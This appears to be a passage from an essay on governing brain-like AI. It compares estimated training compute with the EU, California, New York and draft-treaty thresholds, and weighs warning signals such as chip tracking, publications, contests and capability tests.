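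Alexander disagrees with Byrnes about what would happen next. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, the first big commercial success based on it, and Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have, any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model as large as a human brain. He expects progress to resume from wherever language models stop, at about the same speed.

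He also thinks the laboratories won't risk much on new methods while language models keep improving. If the models stopped improving, the laboratories would spend a few months trying alternatives others had already proposed. Until then, a small group could have little competition in developing a promising method, but it would have to catch up with language models that were still getting better. Once the models stopped improving, they would be easier to catch, but many more groups would be looking for a new method.

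### Legal thresholds

Several laws use training computation to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The table compares them with Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP for training a brain-like system:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Threshold divided by Byrnes's figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, usual sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 5 |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 500 |
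| California's SB 53, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 5,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 5,000 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category, based on its capabilities. California's law took effect in January 2026, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

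A run of the size Byrnes expects would be far below all of these thresholds, but the first useful version might not be. If it needed 1,000 times as much computation, as Greenblatt suggests, it would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the American thresholds too if Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed is right. The dispute about premise 5 therefore affects premise 6. Existing laws might catch a method that started out inefficient, but would probably miss one that needed little computation from the start.

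Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors could train a brain-like system, so it would be only slightly useful for governments to know where the giant data centers are and what code they run. Cost wouldn't exclude many people. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at roughly $200,000, falling to about $30,000 in five years. At those prices, Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP would cost about $13,000 now and $2,000 in five years.

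Knoche, by contrast, considers it unlikely that a new algorithm will make limits on training irrelevant, because he expects human-like learning to take more computation. But even if he is right, present thresholds could be too high. He puts the minimum for training at roughly a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer GPU. A thousand RTX 4090 cards running at their basic speed for a year would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

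The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Scher's estimate of algorithmic progress, has proposed much lower limits. Its draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also require governments to register groups of chips with more computing power than about 16 H100s. Byrnes's figure is just inside the monitored range, and the year-long run on a thousand gaming cards would be illegal. The draft would also restrict some research on better algorithms, because a fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as training gets more efficient.

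### Other signals

Large purchases of chips are hard to hide, since a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones and the United States restricts their export. Tracking these purchases can show who could carry out a large training run, but not whether someone with a few chips has found a better algorithm. It is therefore most useful if new methods first become powerful on large clusters.

Publications could give much earlier warning. DeepSeek published most of its important methods before its models became famous. Byrnes expects papers on brain-like AI to be public too, but thinks outsiders will misunderstand them. Researchers who want to replace language models often describe their work as making AI more controllable, robust or interpretable. Byrnes believes most of them are sincere but mistaken. Critics of language models may welcome this research, although he considers it the most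 dangerous kind.

Public contests with fixed limits on data or computation could help experts notice a new method because they measure efficiency directly. If the best data saving in Q Labs' contest jumped from 12-fold to 1,000-fold on a few chips, experts would have good reason to investigate, even if the resulting model was useless to ordinary people. This would work only if the group entered such a contest or published comparable results, and if its method could already learn from text.

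Outsiders can learn from hiring and funding who is looking for a new method, but they can learn very little about how close those groups are to finding one, as with Sutskever's company. They would also miss any group that needs no investors.

Tests of finished systems may also give less warning than they do for language models. A brain-like system would keep learning after testing, so it could fail at a dangerous task during the test and learn to do it a week later. Testers would have to measure how quickly it learns as well as what it can already do.

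Even early notice might not give people much time to respond. Byrnes thinks that if others learned how the method worked, many more groups would try to build it and progress would speed up. If the first group kept the method secret, it might have more time, but outside researchers couldn't test the system or help make it safe.
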